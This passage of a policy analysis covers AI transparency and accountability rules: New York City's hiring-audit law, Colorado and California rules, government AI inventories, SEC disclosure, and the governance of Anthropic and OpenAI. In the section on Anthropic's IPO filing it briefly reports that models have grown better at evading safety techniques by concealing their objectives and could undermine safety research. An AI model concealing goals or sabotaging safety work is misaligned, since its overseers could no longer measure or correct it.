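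DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a candidate's right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an alternative.

Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* recounts that Colorado legislators postponed the state's 2024 act to 30 June 2026. They then replaced it with a new act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, so the original will never take effect. The new act drops the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

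Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers software that "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. A deployer must first give notice that it uses such software, and a prominent link is enough. If the result is unfavourable, the deployer must describe the decision and the software's part in it within 30 days. It must also explain how to request the software's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data the software used. The person affected can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable".

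A rejected job applicant might learn from this disclosure that a program ranked her using her work history, but not why she ranked low. Loan applicants are better off because federal law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. A Colorado lender can put the disclosure and the reasons in one letter.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time job. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects that many industries likely to use the software the act covers are exempt. Most health-care providers, for example, are exempt except when they make employment decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's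 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the act's start.

California relies on regulations under its existing privacy and civil-rights laws. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the privacy law must notify people before using automated technology for a significant decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. People can then ask how the technology reached its result about them, and can sometimes opt out. But these rules apply only where the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. If a manager understands the tool's score, weighs it against other information and has the authority to reject it, the employer does not have to give notice, although the same tool could easily fall under Colorado's act.

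California's privacy law also exempts personal data covered by the federal financial-privacy law, so the bank's loan applicants would probably gain nothing from these rules. Separate civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years but not to publish it.

| Rules | Public | Regulator | Person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
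| EU AI Act, stand-alone systems (from 2 December 2027) | Database entry for each product; public bodies' entries, with a summary of their rights assessment | Technical documentation on request; results of rights assessments | Notice; explanation on request after a seriously harmful decision |
| New York City (since July 2023) | Summary of the yearly bias audit | Nothing routine | Notice ten business days before use |
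| Colorado (from 1 January 2027) | Nothing, except where a deployer posts its notice publicly | Nothing routine; companies keep records for three years | Notice; account of the software's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision |
| California privacy rules (from 1 January 2027) | Nothing | Summary information on risk assessments from April 2028; full assessments on request | Notice before use; explanation on request |

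New York City's law is the only one of the four that makes private employers publish how a tool's results differ between groups.

### What the bias audit measures

Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply for a job, and the software advances 40 of the men and 24 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

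Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, though it doesn't prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software.

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of scorers could therefore select some groups at much lower rates than others and still publish a good ratio.

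*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the team could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Suppose that another 20 people applied in the example above but didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 24 out of 100 and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the software advanced them all, the rate would be 44 out of 100 and the ratio would rise to 1.1. Using the same method on the published audits, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with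 missing data are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

Employers can also pool their data with other customers of the same vendor. Suppose one employer advances 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, while another advances 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. Together they advance 80 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.875, so the second employer can post an audit that looks fine. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to recommend this pooling, and argues for calculating ratios separately for each position.

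Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that generated scores for imaginary applicants with a random-number function, which cannot show how the tool treats real ones.

### Why so few employers posted anything

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

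Only 18 employers had posted an audit report and only 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell students, so it may not represent other employers, such as those that hire warehouse workers. The students who did the search also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

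A missing notice doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have sent the notice by email, or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how their recruiters use the scores, which outsiders can't see.

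Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but they couldn't calculate what share of covered employers had done so. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, so the law had changed at least one employer's behaviour.

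Some employers probably hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the sample had removed a report with two low ratios before the study began.

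The results from Wright and colleagues and the later study by Gerchick and colleagues aren't directly comparable, although the later results seem much worse. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. Each audit contains many ratios, so a few low ones can affect a large share of audits. The later sample was also bigger and covered another year.

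An employer with a bad result has a financial reason not to publish it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost much more. The federal part of that threat weakened in 2025, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to close complaints based only on unequal outcomes, but rejected applicants can still sue.

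### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

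The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The gap suggests that the department didn't know what a good audit looked like or didn't check carefully. It had rarely used its own investigation procedures or asked the city's technology office for help.

But researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had found all 32 companies through audits the companies had already published, so the comparison provides no evidence about employers that posted nothing, who are the larger worry. The two studies also differ on the department's powers. Wright and colleagues wrote that it couldn't investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's office concluded that it could but rarely did.

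The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had barely looked for any. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells Local Law 144 audits, expect more consistent enforcement if the city keeps its promises. That seems right for employers that have posted an audit, but an employer that has posted nothing still faces little risk of enforcement unless somebody complains.

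### Governments as deployers

Public agencies also use AI to make decisions about people, and residents usually can't switch to a different agency. Many governments publish lists of these uses, but the lists mostly depend on each agency to identify its own systems, which is much the same weakness as in the New York hiring law.

US federal agencies have had to compile yearly inventories of their AI uses since a 2020 executive order, and Congress later wrote the duty into law. The combined inventory for 2024 had about 2,100 entries, and agencies classed roughly 350 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Some of that rise may reflect better record-keeping, since an earlier GAO review found incomplete or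 inaccurate entries in 15 of 20 inventories. The inventories leave out intelligence agencies and national security systems, and the Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual uses.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers fewer tools in more detail. Public bodies complete a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The record names the tool's owner and describes its purpose, data, risks and human oversight. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than law. The register held only 33 records by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, but it has grown since.

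The American list includes many office tools that would never need a British record, so the totals can't show which government uses more AI or is more open about it. The British records should be more useful to a person challenging a decision, but only if a record exists. In 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions released an internal analysis which had found that software for flagging possible fraud in claims for benefit advances picked out people of some ages and nationalities more than others. The public learned this from a freedom-of-information request, not from the register.

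A government can also complete an inventory without listing any systems. California requires its technology department to list the state's high-risk automated decision systems. In 2025, the news site CalMatters reported that nearly 200 state bodies had responded and none had declared such a system, although the state used software to predict whether prisoners would reoffend and to flag suspicious unemployment claims. Officials could defend those responses by arguing that staff made the final decisions.

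New York City has a separate law on its own agencies' tools. A city spokesperson told Route Fifty that the city's March 2026 report documented a record number of tools (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). But state auditors criticised the city's reliance on agencies to report their own systems. A 2025 audit of New York State's agencies, covered by Government Technology, found that safeguards had fallen behind the use of AI, which included monitoring prisoners' phone calls.

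The EU's approach could work better because, from December 2027, public authorities won't be allowed to use a high-risk system that its vendor hasn't registered. Officials will therefore have to check the register before buying one. An agency could still wrongly decide that its software isn't high-risk, but the vendor's public entry would contradict that decision unless the vendor made the same mistake.

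### Small deployers and the information they lack

A small lender or a ten-person recruitment firm can write a notice cheaply. Explaining a decision or testing for bias is harder, because the vendor usually holds the information about how the software works.

New York City made employers solely responsible for audits, partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can normally examine the model or its training data. Pooled audits cost less, since one set of calculations can serve many customers, but they don't show what happens at any one employer. A small employer can't safely rely on what the vendor supplies. DLA Piper advises companies not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law, and suggests a review by outside lawyers.

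Colorado gives deployers more help. Developers must tell them what the software is for, what kinds of data trained it, where it shouldn't be used and how to monitor it, and must notify them of important updates. If the software discriminates, a court divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own violations to the other. The 2024 act would have excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its impact assessments. The replacement has no exemption for small companies, but it doesn't require impact assessments at all, so small deployers are probably better off.

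In the EU, the simpler documentation rules mainly help small vendors. A small bank must still give the same notices and do the same rights assessment as a large one, although it can rely on an assessment the vendor has already done for a similar use.

It makes sense to give vendors most of the testing work, because one vendor can test a product once for hundreds of customers. But vendors don't know where each deployer set the cut-off score or which applicants got an interview, so they can't do all of it. A small deployer could reasonably report those facts, and how often its staff overruled the software, without paying for a full audit.

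Colorado's act doesn't solve the problem of developers withholding information from deployers. A deployer, such as a lender, must tell a rejected applicant which personal data the software used only "to the extent" that the developer has supplied the information. If the developer hasn't, the lender can leave those details out of its reply. The applicant can't sue either company under the act, so she would have to persuade the attorney general's office to look into her case.

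## What do listed companies have to tell investors about AI?

If the bank that refused the loan applicant is listed on a stock exchange, it must also disclose information to its shareholders. US securities law applies to AI governance through general disclosure duties, not through a chapter on AI. A listed company must answer the questions on the forms of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US financial regulator, and must not mislead investors in those answers or anywhere else.

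### Materiality

Most of these duties cover only material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would consider important when making an investment decision (Vigilant 2026). The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A 2% chance of losing half the company's value could therefore be material, while the certain loss of a few thousand dollars would not be.

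Materiality doesn't by itself create a duty to disclose. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, though they can sue over half-truths. Under that rule, investors could sue a bank for praising its screening software's fairness after its own tests found bias, but not for never mentioning the software. The SEC can still act against a company that omits information that SEC forms require.

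The forms are the annual report, which the chief executive and finance chief must certify, and the proxy statement, which goes to shareholders before their yearly meeting. AI can come up in several places:

| Part of the filing | What the SEC's rules ask for | What the bank might have to write |
|---|---|---|
| Business description | Main products, services and competition | That software screens most of its consumer loans |
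| Risk factors | What makes the shares risky | That it depends on one vendor, or that biased refusals could lead to lawsuits |
| Cybersecurity | How it manages threats to its systems, and who oversees this | How it checks the vendor's security |
| Legal proceedings | Significant pending lawsuits | A discrimination case over the software |
| Management's discussion | Known trends likely to affect results | That automation is cutting costs, or that loan losses are rising |
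| Proxy statement | The board's role in overseeing risk | Which committee, if any, watches over AI |

Listed companies must report material cybersecurity incidents within four business days, but the rule covers harm to a company's own systems and data. If a listed developer's model broke into another listed company's systems, the victim might be the only one of the two required to file a report, unless the incident also affected the developer's own systems.

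### How many companies mention AI, and how much they reveal

Large US companies have quickly increased their disclosures about AI risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in their 2025 annual reports, up from 12% in 2023. The accounting firm EY examined filings from Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, and found that 48% mentioned AI risk as part of their board's oversight in 2025, up from 16% a year earlier.

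An SEC advisory committee relied on less favorable figures. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a source cited by the committee found that 60% of S&P 500 companies viewed AI as a material risk, 40% provided AI-related disclosures and 15% disclosed board oversight of AI. The law firm doesn't explain the method behind these figures. The first two seem inconsistent, since companies usually identify material risks in their risk factors, which are themselves disclosures. Perhaps "AI-related disclosures" meant something more detailed than a risk factor. The 15% isn't comparable with EY's 48%, because EY looked at much larger companies and counted any mention of AI in the description of the board's work.

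Investors can also learn almost nothing from a mention of AI risk. A statement such as "AI may produce inaccurate or biased results, which could harm our reputation" would be true of almost any large company. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analysed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but many of the disclosures were generic or didn't explain what the company was doing about the risk. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often.

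The law partly explains why these disclosures are bland. A company that publishes a forecast gets some protection from lawsuits if it attaches "meaningful" warnings. This encourages its lawyers to add warnings but gives them little reason to reveal a weakness that rivals or plaintiffs could use. To discourage this, the SEC has since 2020 required companies to put generic risks under a separate heading at the end of the risk factors section, and to add a short summary if the section is longer than 15 pages.

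Several courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. A listed AI developer that has already lost control of a model during a test would therefore be taking a legal risk if it described such an event as merely possible.

### Exaggerated claims about AI

Companies also get into trouble for making exaggerated claims about AI, which lawyers call "AI washing". The SEC announced its first two settled cases of this kind in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it used their data and machine learning to choose investments, an ability it didn't have. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

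Neither firm was listed on a stock exchange, and neither was Joonko, a recruitment start-up. In June 2024, the SEC charged Joonko's founder with raising at least $21 million through false claims about the company's customers and its AI. In October 2024, Rimar Capital and two people connected with it agreed to pay $310,000 over claims about AI-driven trading.

The first case against a company that had been publicly traded came in January 2025. Presto Automation sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants and claimed that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders needed human help. Presto paid no fine, partly because of its poor finances. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. Prosecutors alleged that Nate's AI completed effectively none of the purchases, and that contractors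 in the Philippines did the work by hand.

The SEC is still looking for such cases. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's enforcement chief said staff are watching for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. Private investors also sue, and Cornerstone Research, which tracks securities class actions, counted 15 related to AI in 2024, up from seven in 2023.

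All of these SEC cases concerned what a product could do or how well it was selling. None concerned a company that falsely claimed to have safety tests or human oversight. The same law would apply to such a claim if investors relied on it, but a violation would be harder to prove. An investigator can count how many burger orders needed a human, but can't check a statement like "We take a rigorous approach to safety" in the same way, and courts often dismiss such language as puffery that no sensible investor would rely on. Securities law may therefore punish a specific false promise but not a vague one, which gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

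### The proposal for an AI rule

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel that represents investors' interests, wanted something more uniform. On 4 December 2025 it adopted a recommendation by 14 votes to two with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Companies would have to:

- define what they mean by "artificial intelligence"
- disclose how their board oversees the use of AI, if it does
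- report the material effects of AI on their internal operations, such as job cuts, and separately on what they sell to consumers

Under the plan described by Crowell & Moring, the SEC would fit these items into its existing rules and give companies up to a year to prepare. FreeWritings.law says the recommendation is similar in spirit to the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules.

The board item would probably add the most. Companies currently have to describe the board's role in overseeing risk in general, so they can comply without mentioning AI. A company could respond to the board item in two sentences, and even "nobody" would be an informative answer. The definition item would add less, because one suggested approach would let each company write its own definition, and two companies could then use the same word to report very different things. The clear and comparable information the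 committee wants would require common measures as well as common headings.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, rejected the idea the same day. He warned the agency against writing "prescriptive disclosure requirements" for every new development in business, Crowell & Moring reports. His main argument was that existing rules already require companies to report on AI if it is material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Hester Peirce, another commissioner, questioned whether disclosures should "force conformity" when industries adopt AI in different ways.

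Both objections have some merit. Securities law covered the internet without a rule specific to it, and a rule written around the chatbots of 2023 would already look dated. A fixed list also leads companies to write text only because it is required. But Atkins's argument depends on companies judging materiality in roughly the same way, and the committee blamed today's inconsistent disclosures partly on companies' uncertainty about what is material. If one bank describes its lending software and a similar bank doesn't, an investor can't tell whether the second bank uses less AI or its lawyers are more cautious about disclosure.

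The SEC has since moved further from the committee's position. In March 2026, Atkins spoke of "a minimum effective dose of regulation" (*SEC Hosts Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2026). In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, he also discussed a suggestion from some commenters that companies be allowed to leave out anything on the SEC's existing list that they consider immaterial. That change would give companies' judgement even more weight. An AI disclosure rule looks very unlikely under this leadership.

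### Shareholders who ask for a report

Shareholders can also ask for information. Under SEC Rule 14a-8, an investor who has held at least $2,000 of a company's shares for three years can put a short proposal on the ballot at the annual meeting. In 2024, the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, used the rule to ask Apple and Netflix for reports on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines they followed. The proposals won about 37% of votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix. Both failed, and neither would have been binding, but managers don't like to ignore requests with that much support.

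This route may soon close, because the SEC (2026) proposed in September 2026 to rescind the rule. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, argues that Congress never gave the agency authority over which subjects shareholders may vote on, and that the states should decide. He adds that the change would not abolish shareholder proposals. It might still end many of them, at least for a while, because no state currently requires companies to publish them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. An investor could still send out separate voting materials, but that costs far more than putting a 500-word proposal on the company's own ballot.

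### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must publish a prospectus, and it is legally liable for material errors in it, even honest ones. That gives a prospectus more legal weight than a system card. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI has submitted a draft confidentially. Outsiders can't read it until the company files publicly, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. SpaceX, which took over xAI earlier in the year, went public in June 2026. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October and has since listed on Nasdaq, raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

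The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They include a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Some of the less dramatic passages are more informative about governance. Anthropic warns that because its models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, a misaligned model inside the company could undermine that research or introduce flaws into later models. It also reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

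California receives confidential summaries of this kind of internal risk, which the public can't request. Here Anthropic described the risk publicly, because investors might sue if it didn't. But the quoted warnings are vague, as risk factors usually are. An investor can't tell from "may decline" how well the measurements work now, or what result would make Anthropic stop.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who worries a great deal about AI catastrophe, finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. This is compatible with Nolan's account, because most of a very long list of risks can concern competitors, lawsuits and the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as committing Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators, but to slowing frontier development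 only if the rest of the industry does the same.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is most precise about who controls the company. It explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

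Buyers of Anthropic's shares can learn who appoints the directors meant to protect the company's mission, and who could bypass those directors. Beyond deciding whether to buy, they can do little with this information. If a shareholder requested a report on safety tests, the founders could vote it down even if every other shareholder supported it.

### Risks to the company and risks to everyone else

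Suppose a developer worth $400 billion faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $4 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $4 billion a year. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $400 million a year. That is 0.1% of the company's value, and an investor could reasonably care more about next quarter's sales. At least nine-tenths of the expected damage would fall on other people.

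Harm to many people can also go unreported if it costs the company little. If the bank's software wrongly refused 2,000 applicants a year and each loan would have earned $500, the bank would lose $1 million. The applicants might have lost a home or a business, but $1 million is immaterial to a bank that earns $5 billion, unless a lawsuit or a regulator makes the refusals more expensive.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) compares the company's prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti created. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the risks to people other than investors. It would include who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Delaware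 law already requires public benefit corporations such as Anthropic to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts more than the results.

Some investors would want such a document for financial reasons. A pension fund that owns a little of every large company loses money when one of them damages the others, even if that company's own shares do well. The SEC's test doesn't reflect that interest, because it covers only what matters to an investor in the company making the disclosure. EU sustainability-reporting law uses a wider test called double materiality, under which a company must report its significant effects on people and the environment as well as the risks to its own finances. But the EU has recently exempted all but its largest companies, and the reporting standards have no requirements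 specific to AI.

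## Which executives answer for what a company discloses?

The chief executive and finance chief of a listed bank must personally certify its annual report, and they risk prison if they knowingly certify a false one. California's SB 53 does not require executives to certify a frontier AI framework, and it holds the company responsible if the framework is misleading.

A company or a legislature can make a person answer for AI disclosures in several ways:

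| Arrangement | What it means for the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named contact | Answers officials' questions, perhaps with no say over the AI | Contacts in New York's disclosure statement |
| Officer with authority | Can set or waive safeguards, and perhaps stop a release | Chief AI officers in US federal agencies |
| Certifying officer | Signs a statement that a disclosure is accurate | Chief executives and finance chiefs of US listed companies |
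| Personally liable officer | Can face a fine, a ban or worse if the company breaks the rules | Senior managers of British banks |

One person can hold several of these roles, but a company can also split them between people. At a bank, for example, the head of AI risk might have the power to switch off the loan-screening software, while a lawyer with no power over the software signs the bank's disclosures.

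### What AI rules require

SB 53 doesn't require a named contact. A transparency report must include "a mechanism" for communicating with the developer, and a web form would apparently be enough. A framework can describe internal governance by referring to committees without identifying anyone. According to the text from the California Legislature, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to the developer, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

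SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have gone further by making developers put senior staff in charge of compliance and send the attorney general a yearly statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Early drafts treated a false statement as perjury, but legislators removed that penalty before passing the bill.

New York's disclosure statement gives officials three contacts. The state might eventually require certification too, because the office that will run the RAISE Act is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already requires it of banks. Each year, a bank's top executive and its head of information security must sign a statement either certifying that the bank complied with the department's cybersecurity rules or admitting that it didn't. It isn't clear whether the office's rulemaking power would let it require such signatures.

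The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs: overseeing how the company manages the risk, managing it day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the whole process is adequate. The Code suggests giving oversight to a board committee and day-to-day management to executives such as the head of research. It suggests giving the monitoring job to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development, so that whoever monitors the risk isn't also under pressure to finish the model quickly.

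Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires each US federal agency to have a chief AI officer. An agency must stop using a "high-impact" AI system, such as software that helps decide who gets a benefit, if it lacks a required safeguard, unless the chief AI officer waives that safeguard in writing. The officer can do so if the safeguard would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work, and must report the waiver to the budget office. But the memorandum also directs chief AI officers to promote the use of AI, which gives them a reason to grant waivers freely.

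China has gone furthest towards personal liability. Its Cybersecurity Law lets officials fine the managers directly responsible for some violations, and its generative AI rules refer to that law for penalties.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer share the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. Before they decide, internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, as they do every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report, the colleagues' criticisms and the decision only afterward.

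The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. This extra approval is sensible because a company under competitive pressure could use that argument to justify almost anything.

The post of Responsible Scaling Officer has existed since the company's first policy in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The officer also reviews major contracts and receives staff complaints that the company has broken the policy. Staff can complain to another executive instead, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree about a release.

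In October 2024 Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. A chief science officer has the authority to stop a project, but wouldn't have the independence that the EU's Code suggests for the monitoring role.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision on whether to release a model and which remaining risks to accept. A Safety Advisory Group of staff members first receives the test results and planned safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

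OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's Code, has a section on who is responsible for managing risk. The section names OpenAI OpCo LLC for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU, and gives the Irish company's board the job of overseeing risk for EU purposes. The section does not say which executive is in charge.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company hadn't previously named the executive this work reported to. The public therefore learned the name from OpenAI's dispute with a newspaper, three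 months after the company had published its framework.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's decision procedure requires an executive to certify that a system card is accurate. Both companies have held models back, however. OpenAI delayed a release in September after its researchers raised security concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Warnings can evidently stop a release when the chief executive accepts them, but it is much less clear that a safety officer could stop one if the chief executive did not accept the warnings.

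### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. He explained why in The Atlantic, writing that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as more about the company's culture than about a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

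Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI calls the method "iterative deployment" and could reasonably answer that some problems appear only when many people use a model.

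Certifying the reports wouldn't have settled this disagreement, because every sentence in a safety report can be true even if the company released the model too soon. Robinson led the writing of the reports, but the company's framework assigned the release decision to someone else.

Three other safety employees, whom OpenAI had dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, also published a letter about the company's culture. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a press leak and warn that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council because all three have "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". When three bodies share oversight, each can assume that another is dealing with a problem,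 although the letter writers may have addressed all three simply to reach a wide audience.

### Certification under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had told Congress that he relied on the company's accountants. The Act makes that defence harder to use. Under section 302, the chief executive and finance chief must sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report, stating that they:

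1. have reviewed the report
2. know of no material false statement or omission in it
3. believe that the financial information gives a fair picture of the company
4. are responsible for the controls that bring important information to them, and have evaluated whether those controls work
5. have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in financial controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with an important role in those controls

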